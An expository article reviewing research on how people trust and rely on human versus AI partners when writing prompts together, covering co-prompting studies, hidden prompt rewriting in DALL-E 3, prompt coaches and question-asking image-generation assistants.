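# Trust in human and AI partners in collaborative prompt writing and creative teamwork

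## Trust, reliance and writing prompts together

A prompt is the text a person gives a generative AI system to tell it what text, images, sound or video to produce. People usually write prompts alone, but some write them with a colleague or friend and discuss both the wording and the results. In that setting, they tend to take the other person's judgement more seriously than the AI's. *When Teams Embrace AI* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported this tendency from interviews with eighteen students who had designed stage sets in pairs. Researchers have since compared trust in human and AI partners in larger experiments, with mixed results, partly because "trust" and "AI" can each mean several things.

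### Why the first prompt often fails

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. This includes photographs and recordings as well as words, but here the term means text. A prompt can be a simple request for a poem about trees, or it can also include examples of the desired answer, a format, a style, a role for the model and background facts. Few people stop at one attempt. The survey uses the term "prompt engineering" for the repeated process of running a prompt, judging the output and changing the wording.

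Suppose two designers, Ines and Karl, ask an image generator for "a poster for a harbour festival". They want fishing boats and an empty patch of sky for the date, but the generator returns white yachts under a blue sky, which also fits the prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of natural language for instructing machines, treats such prompts as efficient descriptions of a very large class of images. "A cat" describes any cat, so people who want a particular one have to keep adding words. The paper cites a collection of sessions with the image generator Midjourney, compiled by Don-Yehiya and colleagues in 2023, in which prompts grew longer from one attempt to the next and drifted towards phrasings that the model handled more reliably.

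Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, attribute the failure to two gaps in knowledge. The user does not know how the model interprets words, and the system has no access to what the user wants. Trial and error narrows both gaps slowly. The user may also not have decided what they want yet. Some people in the study discovered their preferences only when the system showed them visual alternatives.

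A good model can guess some of what a prompt leaves out, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed between one and fifteen details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions, then had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, write a full description from the rest. Without asking any questions, the model supplied about 15% of the missing details. A larger model might do better, but some details can't be guessed. In the paper's example of a family at breakfast, the type of wood the table is made of hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

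### Writing prompts with someone else

Han and colleagues define co-prompting as two or more people sharing and discussing prompts for a generative AI system. This definition covers quite different arrangements. In their workshop, one person typically typed on a shared screen while the other commented. In *Show Me Your Prompts!*, Joshi and Yeh (2026) instead gave eight pairs a shared document in which each person wrote their own prompts to GPT-5.4 Mini. They varied how much the partner could see: nothing, a note that AI had produced a passage, the prompt itself once its author had accepted the result, or the whole process live.

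When one partner sees nothing of the other's exchange with the AI, the pair is writing together and using AI but not co-prompting, and could work that way for months without discussing a prompt. According to Joshi and Yeh, this condition best matches Google Docs and Overleaf, where a co-author simply sees new text appear.

When two people write a prompt together, each can check the other's work, but each also has their own idea of what the image should be. If Karl wants lanterns on the water and Ines wants rain, they have to settle that disagreement before they can describe an image to the machine.

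### Three places for the AI

In the harbour example so far, the AI receives the prompt and returns pictures, but takes no part in the conversation between Ines and Karl.

An AI can also help by suggesting or rewriting the prompt. *Lens* (2026) places a language model in front of its image generator. The language model is instructed to turn the user's input into one precise description, add visual details only where they make the scene concrete and coherent, and leave a sufficiently detailed prompt almost untouched. Other helpers ask questions first. After M R and colleagues trained their assistant to do this, it recovered about 78% of the missing details from a simulated user, compared with 28% for the untrained model with the same number of questions. They then tested the assistant with real people, who answered its questions but never saw the final description it sent to the image generator.

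The AI can instead be a teammate with its own task. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, describe human-AI teams as groups whose human and AI members depend on one another's tasks yet act independently. They cite an early case, Charlie, a conversational agent that was a panellist in a 90-minute discussion in 2019. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, set a stricter test that requires a shared objective, complementary abilities, and an exchange that continues beyond a single encounter. For Ines and Karl, such a teammate might be a system that holds the festival's written brief, checks every image against it and recommends one.

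People may trust humans more than one kind of AI partner but not more than another. Ines may ask Karl's opinion of an image, and not the generator's, simply because the generator doesn't offer opinions. Her choice doesn't show how she would treat an AI teammate that recommended an image and explained why. People might even prefer an AI helper to a human one. Six of the sixteen people in Joshi and Yeh's study worried about what their partner would think of the quality of their prompts (only one admitted to judging a partner's), and someone with that worry may well prefer to show a clumsy first draft to a machine. These differences matter when interpreting the stage-design study, where the AI was Midjourney, with GPT-3.5 as an option, and both responded only when the pair prompted them.

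### Trust and its kinds

Most of this research starts from a definition of trust that predates generative AI. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trust is needed only when something is at stake, because partners can cooperate without it when nothing can go wrong.

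Trust also differs from finding someone predictable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody will risk bringing him bad news. Similarly, an image generator that draws yachts whatever the prompt is predictable but unhelpful.

Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the partner, and it has three parts. Ability is whether Karl can recognise a good poster. Integrity is whether he sticks to principles that Ines accepts, such as not passing off other people's work as his own. Benevolence is whether he cares about her interests. A high score on all three makes trust likely but not certain, because people also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust.

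These ideas are hard to apply to an AI, because Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and benevolence seems to require intentions. McGrath and colleagues describe the best-known adaptation, which Lee and See proposed for automated systems in 2004. Ability becomes performance, meaning how reliable and accurate the system is. Integrity becomes process, meaning how well the system's way of working suits the situation and the user's goals. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning what the designers intended. So a person who doubts an AI's "benevolence" may be judging the company that built it.

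Trust can also be divided by what it rests on. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, studied managers and professionals and separated cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and dependability, from affective trust, which rests on emotional closeness and care. Ines has cognitive trust in Karl if he has chosen well before and does what he promises. She has affective trust if she cares about him and believes he cares about her. McAllister argued that colleagues need some cognitive trust before affective trust can grow, but that established affective trust can survive evidence against it because people explain away a friend's lapses. If he was right, a human partner has some protection against losing trust that an AI mostly lacks. An AI can build a record of good work, but it is much less clear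 how it could take part in mutual care.

Georganta and Ulfert distinguish team trust, which is trust in the team as a whole, from trust in any one member. The two can differ, so Ines might have little trust in the AI teammate but still trust the team because she knows that Karl checks the AI's recommendations.

### Acting on a partner's advice

Reliance means acting on a partner's output or advice, whether or not one trusts the partner. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, likewise treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. People often take trust as a sign of reliance, which can mislead because someone may trust a partner without acting on its advice, or act on the advice without trusting the partner.

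Ines and Karl now have two usable images of the harbour, one at night and one at dawn. Karl prefers the night scene. Ines trusts his judgment and would usually let him choose without looking at the images herself. But the printer has just told her that dark pictures come out muddy on the festival's cheap paper, so she picks the dawn scene instead of relying on Karl's judgment, though she still trusts it.

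In a variation of the story, Karl is on a train with no signal, the printer closes in ten minutes, and the AI teammate recommends the dawn scene. Ines thinks its recommendations are not much better than a coin toss, but she sends the dawn scene because she has no time to compare the two options properly. She relies on the AI without trusting it, and anyone who looked only at her behaviour would misread her attitude. Her behaviour can also mislead when little is at stake. If a replacement image takes seconds to make, accepting the AI's choice exposes her to almost no risk, so her acceptance is weak evidence of trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense.

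Appropriate reliance means following a partner when the partner is right and not when the partner is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. An observer can learn little about reliance from agreement alone. If Ines had already settled on the dawn scene before the AI recommended it, the AI did not influence her. For this reason, most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed record a person's decision both before and after the advice.

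The definition also applies only when there is a right answer. Creative work sometimes has one. If the brief asks for the town's striped lighthouse and the night scene shows a plain white tower, recommending the night scene is a mistake. But nobody can score advice about whether dawn is lovelier than night as correct or incorrect, so the definition can't establish whether relying on it is "appropriate". Many of the questions creative partners ask each other are of this kind.

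Researchers often express the gap between trust in human and AI partners as an effect size, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Cohen's d and Hedges' g are two common effect sizes, and by convention a value of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Four possible causes of the preference

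If Ines does take Karl more seriously than the AI, the reason could be intention and authorship. Karl wants the poster to succeed, he shares the idea behind it, and his name will be on it too. One student whom Han and colleagues interviewed called ChatGPT powerful but said that what it generated "cannot represent my feelings". If intention and authorship explain the preference, a more capable system would not change much, because the complaint is not about quality.

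The label "AI" might by itself lower trust. Georganta and Ulfert argue that people have little familiarity or shared experience with AI teammates, and may therefore start out wary of them. Ines might think less of a suggestion from an AI than of the same suggestion from Karl. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what participants believe about its source. One way to do this is a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the AI. Without such a control, a difference in trust may only reflect a difference in what the two partners did.

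Perceived reliability, or how consistently a person believes a partner will deliver what is needed, is a more ordinary explanation. After three rounds of yachts, Ines has good reason to discount the generator, and she would discount a human illustrator who did the same. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people who wrote their own prompts complained that the system ignored instructions or changed elements between rounds, which the researchers concluded undermined trust in the process. A preference based on reliability should shrink as systems improve, so a finding about GPT-3.5 may no longer hold for the models of late 2026.

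That leaves transparency, which is how far a person can see what a system is doing, why, and how sure it is. Ines can ask Karl why he likes the night scene, but an image generator typically returns a picture without reasons. People can be opaque too. When the editor hid prompts from the partner, one of Joshi and Yeh's participants called the arrangement "deceptive", and four of the sixteen linked sharing prompts to trust between collaborators. In that case, the human co-writer risked losing trust by using an AI out of sight.

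## How pairs of designers wrote prompts together

Han and colleagues presented their study at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in May 2024, though a preprint is dated September 2025. They wanted to know what difficulties pairs have when they prompt a generative AI system together, and how each person comes to see the AI and the other human. They discuss trust in one short passage.

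### A poem, five images and two hours

The eighteen participants were students and recent graduates, mostly in design subjects, and three were dancers. None had much experience with generative AI. Han and colleagues paired them at random and gave them Dylan Thomas's poem "Do Not Go Gentle Into That Good Night" in advance. Each pair then joined a two-hour online workshop, which opened with a warm-up game on text prompts. By the end, the pair had to choose at least five sketches or reference images for a stage performance inspired by the poem.

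One person usually typed into Midjourney and shared the screen. Pairs could also use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for text. Both services are hard to reach from mainland China, so some participants worked by remote control, and when the network failed, a researcher typed the prompts that participants dictated. The researchers asked everyone to think aloud and share ideas, and encouraged whoever was typing to listen to the other person. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each participant alone, in Mandarin, for 20 to 30 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, discussed their disagreements and grouped the codes into themes.

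Four pairs began with a plot, working out a story for the performance, then the details of each scene, then the images. The other five began with a concept, such as a theme, a style or a central image, and found the story later. The plot-first pairs seemed to use ChatGPT more. Han and colleagues suspected that training explained the different starting points, since professional stage designers start from the script, while design students often don't plan that far ahead. All three dancers were indeed in plot-first pairs. But two of the four plot-first pairs had only industrial and product designers, so training can't be the whole explanation.

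### Asking before typing, and asking again

All the pairs had to turn a mood into words. P13 and P14 (the participants appear in the paper as P1 to P18) started with "sombrous" and "sad", then talked their way to "dark room" and "whisper", which are more useful to an image generator. In other pairs, one partner consulted the other before changing the prompt. P2 asked P11 which words to use before he typed any, and P1 asked P8 for advice before revising a prompt to follow his own ideas.

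The images often didn't match what the designers intended. P7 and P10 wanted a rock-and-roll feel, so they typed "Rock", and Midjourney drew a stone. They tried "Rock music" and got guitars, which was also not what they meant, and they gave up. The usual Mandarin words for rock music and for a rock have nothing in common, so the pair may not have expected the confusion. Software that rewrites prompts might have caught the ambiguity that a human partner missed. P7 found the exchange discouraging.

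P13 and P14 had similar trouble generating a sad scene of an elderly father standing with his grown son. Midjourney kept drawing the son as a child, and the pictures weren't sad. They speculated about how Midjourney was interpreting their words and rewrote the prompt together. A second person can suggest more rewordings, but neither designer knew how the model would respond to them. Working as a pair therefore did little to close this knowledge gap, one of the two that Wen and colleagues described.

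Partners kept consulting each other after the results came back. P15 asked P16 which images she preferred, and they chose one that P16 liked. P18, who seemed unhappy with a reply from ChatGPT, asked P17 what he thought of it. P17 and P18 had disagreed about the design early on, and neither could persuade the other. They had ChatGPT turn each person's idea into a story, compared the stories, and agreed on a direction.

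Pairs sometimes kept images they had not asked for. Midjourney generated a broken moon for P13 and P14, though their prompt had not mentioned one. P14 had pictured the usual round, glowing moon, but she liked how the broken one changed the atmosphere, and the pair included the image in their final selection. P3 and P4 were puzzled by an image that strayed from their idea until they discussed it and noticed that it matched lines in the poem. They kept it too.

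In one pair, P13 came to think better of the AI's work because she took her human partner's judgement seriously. She first thought the atmosphere of a set of Midjourney images was wrong for the poem, but P14's comments on the first image made her reconsider. P13 said that working alone, she "would probably have dismissed" the whole set.

### What "trusted more" meant

Han and colleagues write that participants "tended to trust their human collaborator more than the generative AI". As evidence, they report that participants invited their partners to judge the quality of the AI's output, and trusted that output only if it matched human ideas, including surprising ones. P17 said he would think the AI's results "more reliable" if he could find someone to check them with him.

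P17's remark is narrower than the general claim. He wanted a second person to look at what the AI had made, and expected to have more confidence in the AI's work afterwards. He was not choosing between a person's idea and the AI's. P13 also came to trust the AI's output through a human partner, after first dismissing the images.

Other participants did compare the AI's ideas with their teammates'. P1 found ChatGPT's ideas about stage design rudimentary, P14 thought Midjourney rigid, and P15 said her teammate's suggestions led to "surprising and innovative" outputs. Most participants saw the AI as a tool, because it could not join their discussions, catch emotional nuance or take part in decisions. P9 disagreed, describing it as a vital team member that made the work more productive and creative. P17 himself compared it to a consultant colleague who helps when people get stuck, which is compatible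 with wanting its work checked, since people check what consultants tell them.

Working with a human partner also had a drawback. P8 said he prompted more cautiously when someone else was present, to avoid mistakes. P7 liked having the AI as a neutral third party whose feelings nobody had to worry about.

### How far the finding goes

Han and colleagues did not use a trust scale or report how many of the eighteen participants trusted their partner more. "Tended to" could therefore mean anything from a bare majority to nearly all of them, and an effect size can't be calculated.

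The behaviour they observed also has other explanations. The researchers had told participants to share ideas and had encouraged the person typing to listen. Even without that instruction, someone who holds the keyboard in a joint project owes the other person a say, whatever they think of the other person's taste. Asking "which one do you like?" can be good manners. (Old friendship is a less likely explanation, given the random pairing.)

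A more serious problem with the comparison is that the human and the AI had different roles. The human partner helped decide what the stage should look like, while Midjourney generated images from the pair's prompts. Like the generator in the harbour example, it offered no opinions. ChatGPT could have offered an opinion on a story, but GPT-3.5 could not see the images. Han and colleagues suspect that the AI's passive role led participants to treat it as a tool. To find out whose judgement people trust more, an experimenter would need to have a human and an AI each recommend an image and see which recommendation participants followed.

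The paper's statements about reliance on the AI also seem to conflict. In the abstract, Han and colleagues suggest that human partners reduced it. In the discussion, they report that participants tended to follow the AI's suggestions and missed chances to explore the task further, and that participants said afterwards that they should not rely on it. They think inexperience may be the reason, since people who lack confidence in a field are more open to suggestions. Both statements could be true if people working alone would have followed the AI even more closely, but nobody in the study worked alone, so it can't show that partners reduced reliance. Han and colleagues do discuss the lack of a different comparison, with pairs designing without any AI, which they left out because they were studying teamwork with AI.

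The sample was also narrow. The participants were university-educated native Chinese speakers, around 20 years old, who prompted in English. The researchers point out that older people might treat an AI as an expert or mistrust it more. The paper quotes the interviews in translation, so P17's word "reliable" is partly the translator's and can't support a fine distinction between trust and perceived reliability.

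The complaint that an AI takes "rock" literally is about an image generator from 2023 or early 2024, and may not apply to the systems of late 2026. P1's wish for a human to supply the feelings is more likely to still apply, as is the wish to stay in charge, which Han and colleagues compare with earlier findings about creative writers.

### With a partner and without one

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) compared working in pairs with working alone, though its participants were programmers. Ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other worked on three programming problems with help from GPT-4.1-mini. They had 17 minutes for each problem. Every student worked once alone with the AI, once with their partner and a shared AI, and once with their partner while each had a private AI. The AI could offer a hint unprompted after five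 seconds in which nobody talked or typed, but at most once every 20 seconds.

| | Alone with AI | Pair with shared AI | Pair with private AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code written by the AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| AI suggestions that students used | 83.1% | 67.2% | 45.0% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions first (1–7) | 2.80 | 6.05 | 2.60 |

The figures in the first row are imprecise. For students working alone, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) runs from about 4% to 67%. One pair took 56% of its code from the AI, which is enough to push a simple average across ten pairs above 5%. The figures near 1% come from a statistical model and are better read as describing a typical pair. The two students in the 56% pair hardly talked to each other, and one of them attributed their heavy use of the AI to habit.

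Even so, a human partner seems able to reduce reliance on an AI. The students' explanations had little to do with trust. One student did not want to look bad "by being reliant on AI when coding with another human". Someone with that worry will use the AI less around other people, even if they think its code is excellent.

Embarrassment over visible prompts can't be the only reason students copied less code in pairs. Copying fell just as much when each student's AI was private, although students felt more responsible only when they shared one. Perhaps they copied less because they had a partner to ask. Requests for information made up 35% of what students said when working alone, compared with 12% to 14% in pairs. Students also occasionally justified their proposals to a partner, which they never did when working alone.

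The students completed an average of 1.4 to 1.7 of the three subtasks, with no significant difference between conditions, so relying less on the AI had no clear effect on how much they completed. Engineering students surveyed for *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) said group work gave them a deeper understanding than AI alone, but this is their own opinion of how they learned.

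*Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with 71 university students in groups of three, some of which had GPT-4o mini in their online workspace. The human-only groups mostly coordinated by negotiating their strategy together. Groups with the AI negotiated less and did more directing, focused more on obstacles and expressed more feeling. Both kinds of group performed equally well. P1 had complained that his pair focused too much on the tool and too little on the creative content, and this experiment suggests that an AI can indeed change how a group organises itself, though without affecting its overall results.

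### What the partner has heard

A human partner has the advantage of having been present for the conversation, and this advantage requires no special trust. *DuoSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) showed this by giving the AI more context than Midjourney had. Twelve pairs in Singapore sat side by side and designed a portable product for commuters. They drew on a shared canvas while the system transcribed their talk. Each person had a separate chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Flash and could attach sketches, the transcript or both to any request.

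Even so, eight of the twelve pairs received responses that left out something the two people had already worked out. One pair planned service hubs at every other bus stop, so that each hub would also cover the neighbouring stops. They sent the chatbot their diagram without the transcript or any written explanation, and it proposed hubs at every train station in the city. When they explained the rule, the chatbot restated it correctly. Another participant selected many sketches and notes and typed "Combine everything". He and his partner had just discussed how two functions should merge, but the AI arranged the material into a picture of a commuter's journey.

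A human partner would probably not have made either mistake, but that is weak evidence of the partner's taste or competence. Designers may turn to each other first because the other person knows what "everything" means. This may not be the only reason, since attaching the transcript did not always close much of the gap between the AI and a human partner. One participant supplied both people's sketches and their discussion, and the AI still turned an idea about clean seats into a wristband that protected the wearer's fingers. Another pair had dropped solar panels from a water bottle to save weight and sent an updated sketch without them. The AI put the panels back, possibly because the old design was still in the chat history, and removed them only when told to.

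Shi and colleagues did not measure trust, but some of their episodes resemble those in the stage-design workshop. One pair already preferred its bottle to a wearable umbrella, and welcomed the AI's advice about cycling because it gave them another reason to doubt the umbrella. In another pair, the AI suggested a carrying pouch with a screen that counted down to the next train. One partner found this "a bit funny" until they worked out together that the screen could appear only near a platform. Again, talking to a human partner kept an AI idea in consideration that one person might have rejected alone.

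### When nobody asks the partner

People don't always consult each other, but the stage-design workshop made consultation unusually hard to avoid because partners shared one screen and both saw every image as it arrived.

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 three-person teams to design a product in 40 minutes, and decided at random when, if at all, each team could use a language model. The model answered only the member who had asked. Some teams had it for 15 minutes while they gathered ideas, and others for 15 minutes afterwards, while they were supposed to be choosing and developing the best ones. Text that the model produced in the later stage was more likely to enter the submission almost word for word, without ever appearing in the team's chat.

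Time pressure and incentives probably explain this better than a sudden trust in AI. A team near its deadline would rather polish its work than spend minutes showing a new idea to two other people, and Huang and colleagues had told the teams that the number of proposals would count. Expert raters scored the late-access teams' work 0.62 standard deviations lower on creativity than the early-access teams' work. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the number of ideas each team had to choose from (about 4 for late-access teams and about 20 for early-access teams), so it is weak evidence that skipping the conversation made the work less creative.

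Teammates can also consult each other rarely when everything is visible. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) describes 14 groups who wrote for a week in documents where every member could see, use and edit the group's AI agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini. Members treated an agent as belonging to whoever had created it, and teammates of the creator made only one of the eleven edits to existing agents. In 57 comment threads, one person made a request to the AI and stopped after a single reply. Teammates joined the exchange in only six threads. Most groups also talked through other channels, so the documents don't record all of their consulting.

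Who operates the AI affects whose opinion counts. In *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (2025), some groups of elementary school pupils chose one member to collect the others' ideas, use the AI and report back. This kept the group together but risked giving one child's preferences too much weight. Other groups let everyone use the AI, which gave each child more freedom but did not necessarily involve those who were already participating little. Han and colleagues expect that designers in the same room would take turns at the keyboard more often than the online pairs in their study did, and might value their human partner even more.

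### Sharing prompts beyond the pair

In the stage-design workshop, the images belonged to both partners, so neither had much reason to guard a prompt, but other people do. For *The Social Construction of Generative AI Prompts* (2024), Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko interviewed 19 members of the Midjourney community and distinguished four ways of prompting: proprietary or solitary, derivative, collaborative, and provocative. These range from exploring alone to influencing how the community prompts. The interviews also revealed a fine line between taking inspiration from someone else's prompt and keeping creative ownership of one's own work. The paper appeared as work in progress, so its four categories are provisional. *Is It AI or Is It Me?* (2024), by the same three researchers, draws on interviews with 19 users and describes prompting as an individual yet social experience.

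Concerns about ownership have different effects in the two settings. P1 worried that an AI could not express his feelings, which is a reason to prefer a human's ideas. A Midjourney user who worries about borrowing too much from another person's prompt has a reason to avoid drawing on other people's work. If authorship helps to explain why people favour a human partner, its effect should be strongest when the partner is a co-author. It may make people less likely to favour a human when the other person is a stranger with a similar style.

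Strangers do help each other with prompts, however. In *Prompt together*, Balducci and Ugolini (2026) observed r/PromptEngineering on Reddit and LearnAITogether on Discord without taking part. Members developed prompts together, partly as a performance for one another, and their informal learning helped them get better results from the AI. They wanted other people's skill with AI. P2 wanted something similar when he asked P11 for prompt words, whereas P15 wanted P16's taste when she asked which image to keep. A person could easily trust someone's skill but not their taste, or the reverse.

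Joshi and Yeh found that writers who knew each other wanted to see their partner's prompts more than they wanted to show their own. All sixteen writers gave first or second place among the four arrangements to seeing a partner's prompt once the partner had accepted the result, and third or fourth place to seeing nothing. Five thought they could learn from a partner's prompts, and one had copied a partner's idea of asking for a more persuasive paragraph. But half described some discomfort about sharing their own prompts. One enjoyed watching a partner's prompts take shape live, "but not if they can see mine".

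Five of the sixteen participants said they might feel less comfortable if the other person had power over them, such as a supervisor. The pairs in the stage-design workshop were students and recent graduates working as equals, so their readiness to ask each other before typing may not carry over to a junior designer paired with a supervisor.

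## When software helps to write the prompt

With Midjourney, the stage designers had to find the right words themselves. Other systems do part of a co-prompter's job of reviewing and improving a draft prompt. Software can rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator, show the user what the prompt lacks, or help the user improve it through several rounds of questions. These methods differ mainly in how much Ines can see and refuse.

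### Rewriting out of sight

When someone sent a prompt to DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-4 rewrote it first, typically by adding detail or restructuring the wording. The image model received GPT-4's version, and the user saw only the picture. The rewriting was meant to improve the images, but OpenAI also used it for safety and moderation, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*.

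In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in December 2023 on 1,893 people from an online panel. Each person had 25 minutes to reproduce one of 15 target images as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. The top fifth received a bonus that tripled their pay. The researchers randomly assigned each person DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with the usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. GPT-4 sometimes rewrote the prompt anyway, so the experiment compares more rewriting with less. None of the participants knew that software might change their words.

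The researchers then used a neural network to score how similar each image was to its target. With little rewriting, DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on the similarity scale. With full rewriting, it won by only 0.0069, so rewriting cut the newer model's advantage by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The effect was smaller than that percentage suggests. DALL-E 3's advantage with little rewriting was about 0.19 standard deviations, and full rewriting reduced it by about 0.11, a small effect by the usual convention.

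The loss from software rewriting is still surprising, because it was slightly larger than what people had gained by adapting their prompts. Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 and found that the better model accounted for about half of the improvement. The other half came from people writing prompts that suited it, which were 24% longer on average.

GPT-4 received each prompt but not the target image the person was trying to reproduce. The system processed each prompt separately, so GPT-4 also had no information from earlier attempts. Suppose the target is a bare table by a window and the user types "a wooden table by a window". Adding a vase of flowers would make the image a worse copy, even though it might look prettier. Jahani and colleagues inspected the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

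Hidden rewriting probably also interferes with trial and error. A user who changes one word can't tell whether the picture changed because of that word or because of something GPT-4 added. If unwanted flowers keep appearing, the user may conclude that the image generator is unreliable and doesn't follow instructions, even though it followed the ones it received.

Rewriting seems to do less harm when there is no target to copy. The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds an experiment from mid-2025 in which 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Rewriting raised the quality score by 3.2%, but the confidence interval ran from a 5.6% loss to a 12.1% gain. This result is too uncertain to support the abstract's claim that rewriting "can modestly improve performance".

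The score came from GPT-4.1 nano, which compared almost 21 million pairs of logos and chose the one in each pair that better satisfied the brief. Human raters who looked at about 19,000 pairs often disagreed with one another. The score did not measure whether a logo matched what its designer had in mind, so someone who pictured a plain woodcut and received a lavish painting of a pine forest could have scored well and still been annoyed.

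Both experiments used DALL-E 3, so even the later one tested an image model from 2023. Newer rewriters may do less damage, especially if they leave detailed prompts nearly unchanged, as the language model in *Lens* is instructed to do. But even a better rewriter would still have to guess what picture Ines has in mind.

### Advice on what is missing

People who refine a prompt without help improve up to a point. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) had 20 students recreate ten images each with Stable Diffusion 3, with ten attempts per image. The gains measured by software levelled off after about the sixth attempt, but the students' own rankings favoured later pictures. Of the 150 pictures they ranked closest to the target, 44 came from the tenth attempt and 21 from the ninth, compared with 15 expected by chance for each attempt.

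For half of the targets, the students could see a similarity score after each attempt, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because the score showed how far off they were but not what to change.

A prompt coach is meant to supply that advice. In *Is Your Prompt Detailed Enough?*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) built one into an image-generating chatbot and compared people with and without it (132 in total). The coach led people to specify more details, although over half had initially believed their prompts were sufficient. It did not significantly improve their experience with the system, even though people without it said they strongly wanted help with prompting.

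The coach also made people think harder about what they were doing. Those who thought harder reported higher "perceived trust calibration", their own sense of trusting a system about as much as it deserves. This is a correlation, so it does not show that the extra thinking improved anyone's calibration.

People can also be wrong about how well they are doing. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) describes a participant who rated himself confident in completing the task even though his picture was not close to the one he was supposed to reproduce. Someone like him might also feel well calibrated, so these self-reports can't show whether a coach leads to appropriate reliance.

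Chen and Sundar, who worked on the 2024 experiment, ran a larger one with other colleagues. They randomly assigned 344 people to a coach that asked for more detail, a coach that looked for stereotypes, or no coach, according to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026). When someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, the stereotype coach warned that the prompt defined female beauty by physical appearance and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest".

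This coach made people more aware of bias and increased their perceived trust calibration. They also felt better able to write effective prompts than people in either of the other groups. But both coached groups found the system more frustrating than the uncoached group did. Some resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", or complained that the system warned them about bias and then drew a biased picture anyway. It also issued a warning about a seemingly harmless request for "a cute toad".

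The stereotype coach served an aim that the user might not share. Changing "girls" to "individuals" makes the prompt less specific and may change who appears in the picture, so it goes beyond helping someone say what they meant. GPT-4's hidden rewriting could change the meaning too, but people can at least see a coach's suggestion and refuse it. Sundar proposes letting users switch the coach off. Ines could tell a human partner like Karl that it's only a toad, and he would probably drop the subject.

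### Several rounds of questions

A helper can avoid some of this guessing by finding out what the user wants before it changes the prompt. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes PASTA, a system developed at Google that does this by showing people pictures.

Suppose Ines types a short prompt for her harbour poster. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes 25 longer versions in five categories, such as rephrasing the prompt or adding detail. A smaller model, trained to predict what will satisfy users, selects four versions, each from a different category. Stable Diffusion XL draws four pictures from each. Ines sees all 16 pictures in four columns and clicks the column she likes best, and PASTA uses her choice to write the next versions. After five rounds she has a final set of pictures, without having read any of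 the longer prompts.

Nabati and colleagues trained PASTA on more than 7,000 five-round sessions with about 100 paid raters, and on over 30,000 simulated sessions. Training on simulated sessions alone made it slightly worse than an untrained Gemini model doing the same job, and training on both kinds worked best. When raters compared the final pictures directly, PASTA showed an 85% relative improvement over the untrained model. The improvement was 20% with a different image generator, Flux.1. The study always compared PASTA with another AI helper, so these figures don't show that using it is better than writing one's own prompts.

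PASTA infers what people want without asking them questions in words. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents three prototypes that do ask questions. Each keeps a "belief graph", an editable record of what might appear in the picture, how likely each thing is and how important it is. One prototype chooses its next question by multiplying each item's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all possible answers are equally likely.

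For the harbour poster, suppose the system gives a 50% chance that Ines wants a night scene, with an importance of 0.9, a 50% chance that she wants nets on the boats, with an importance of 0.2, and a 95% chance that she wants the sea to be visible, with an importance of 0.9. A 50% chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95% chance has about 0.29 bits. Multiplying entropy by importance gives 0.9 for the night scene, 0.2 for the nets and 0.26 for the sea, so the system asks Ines whether she wants a night scene.

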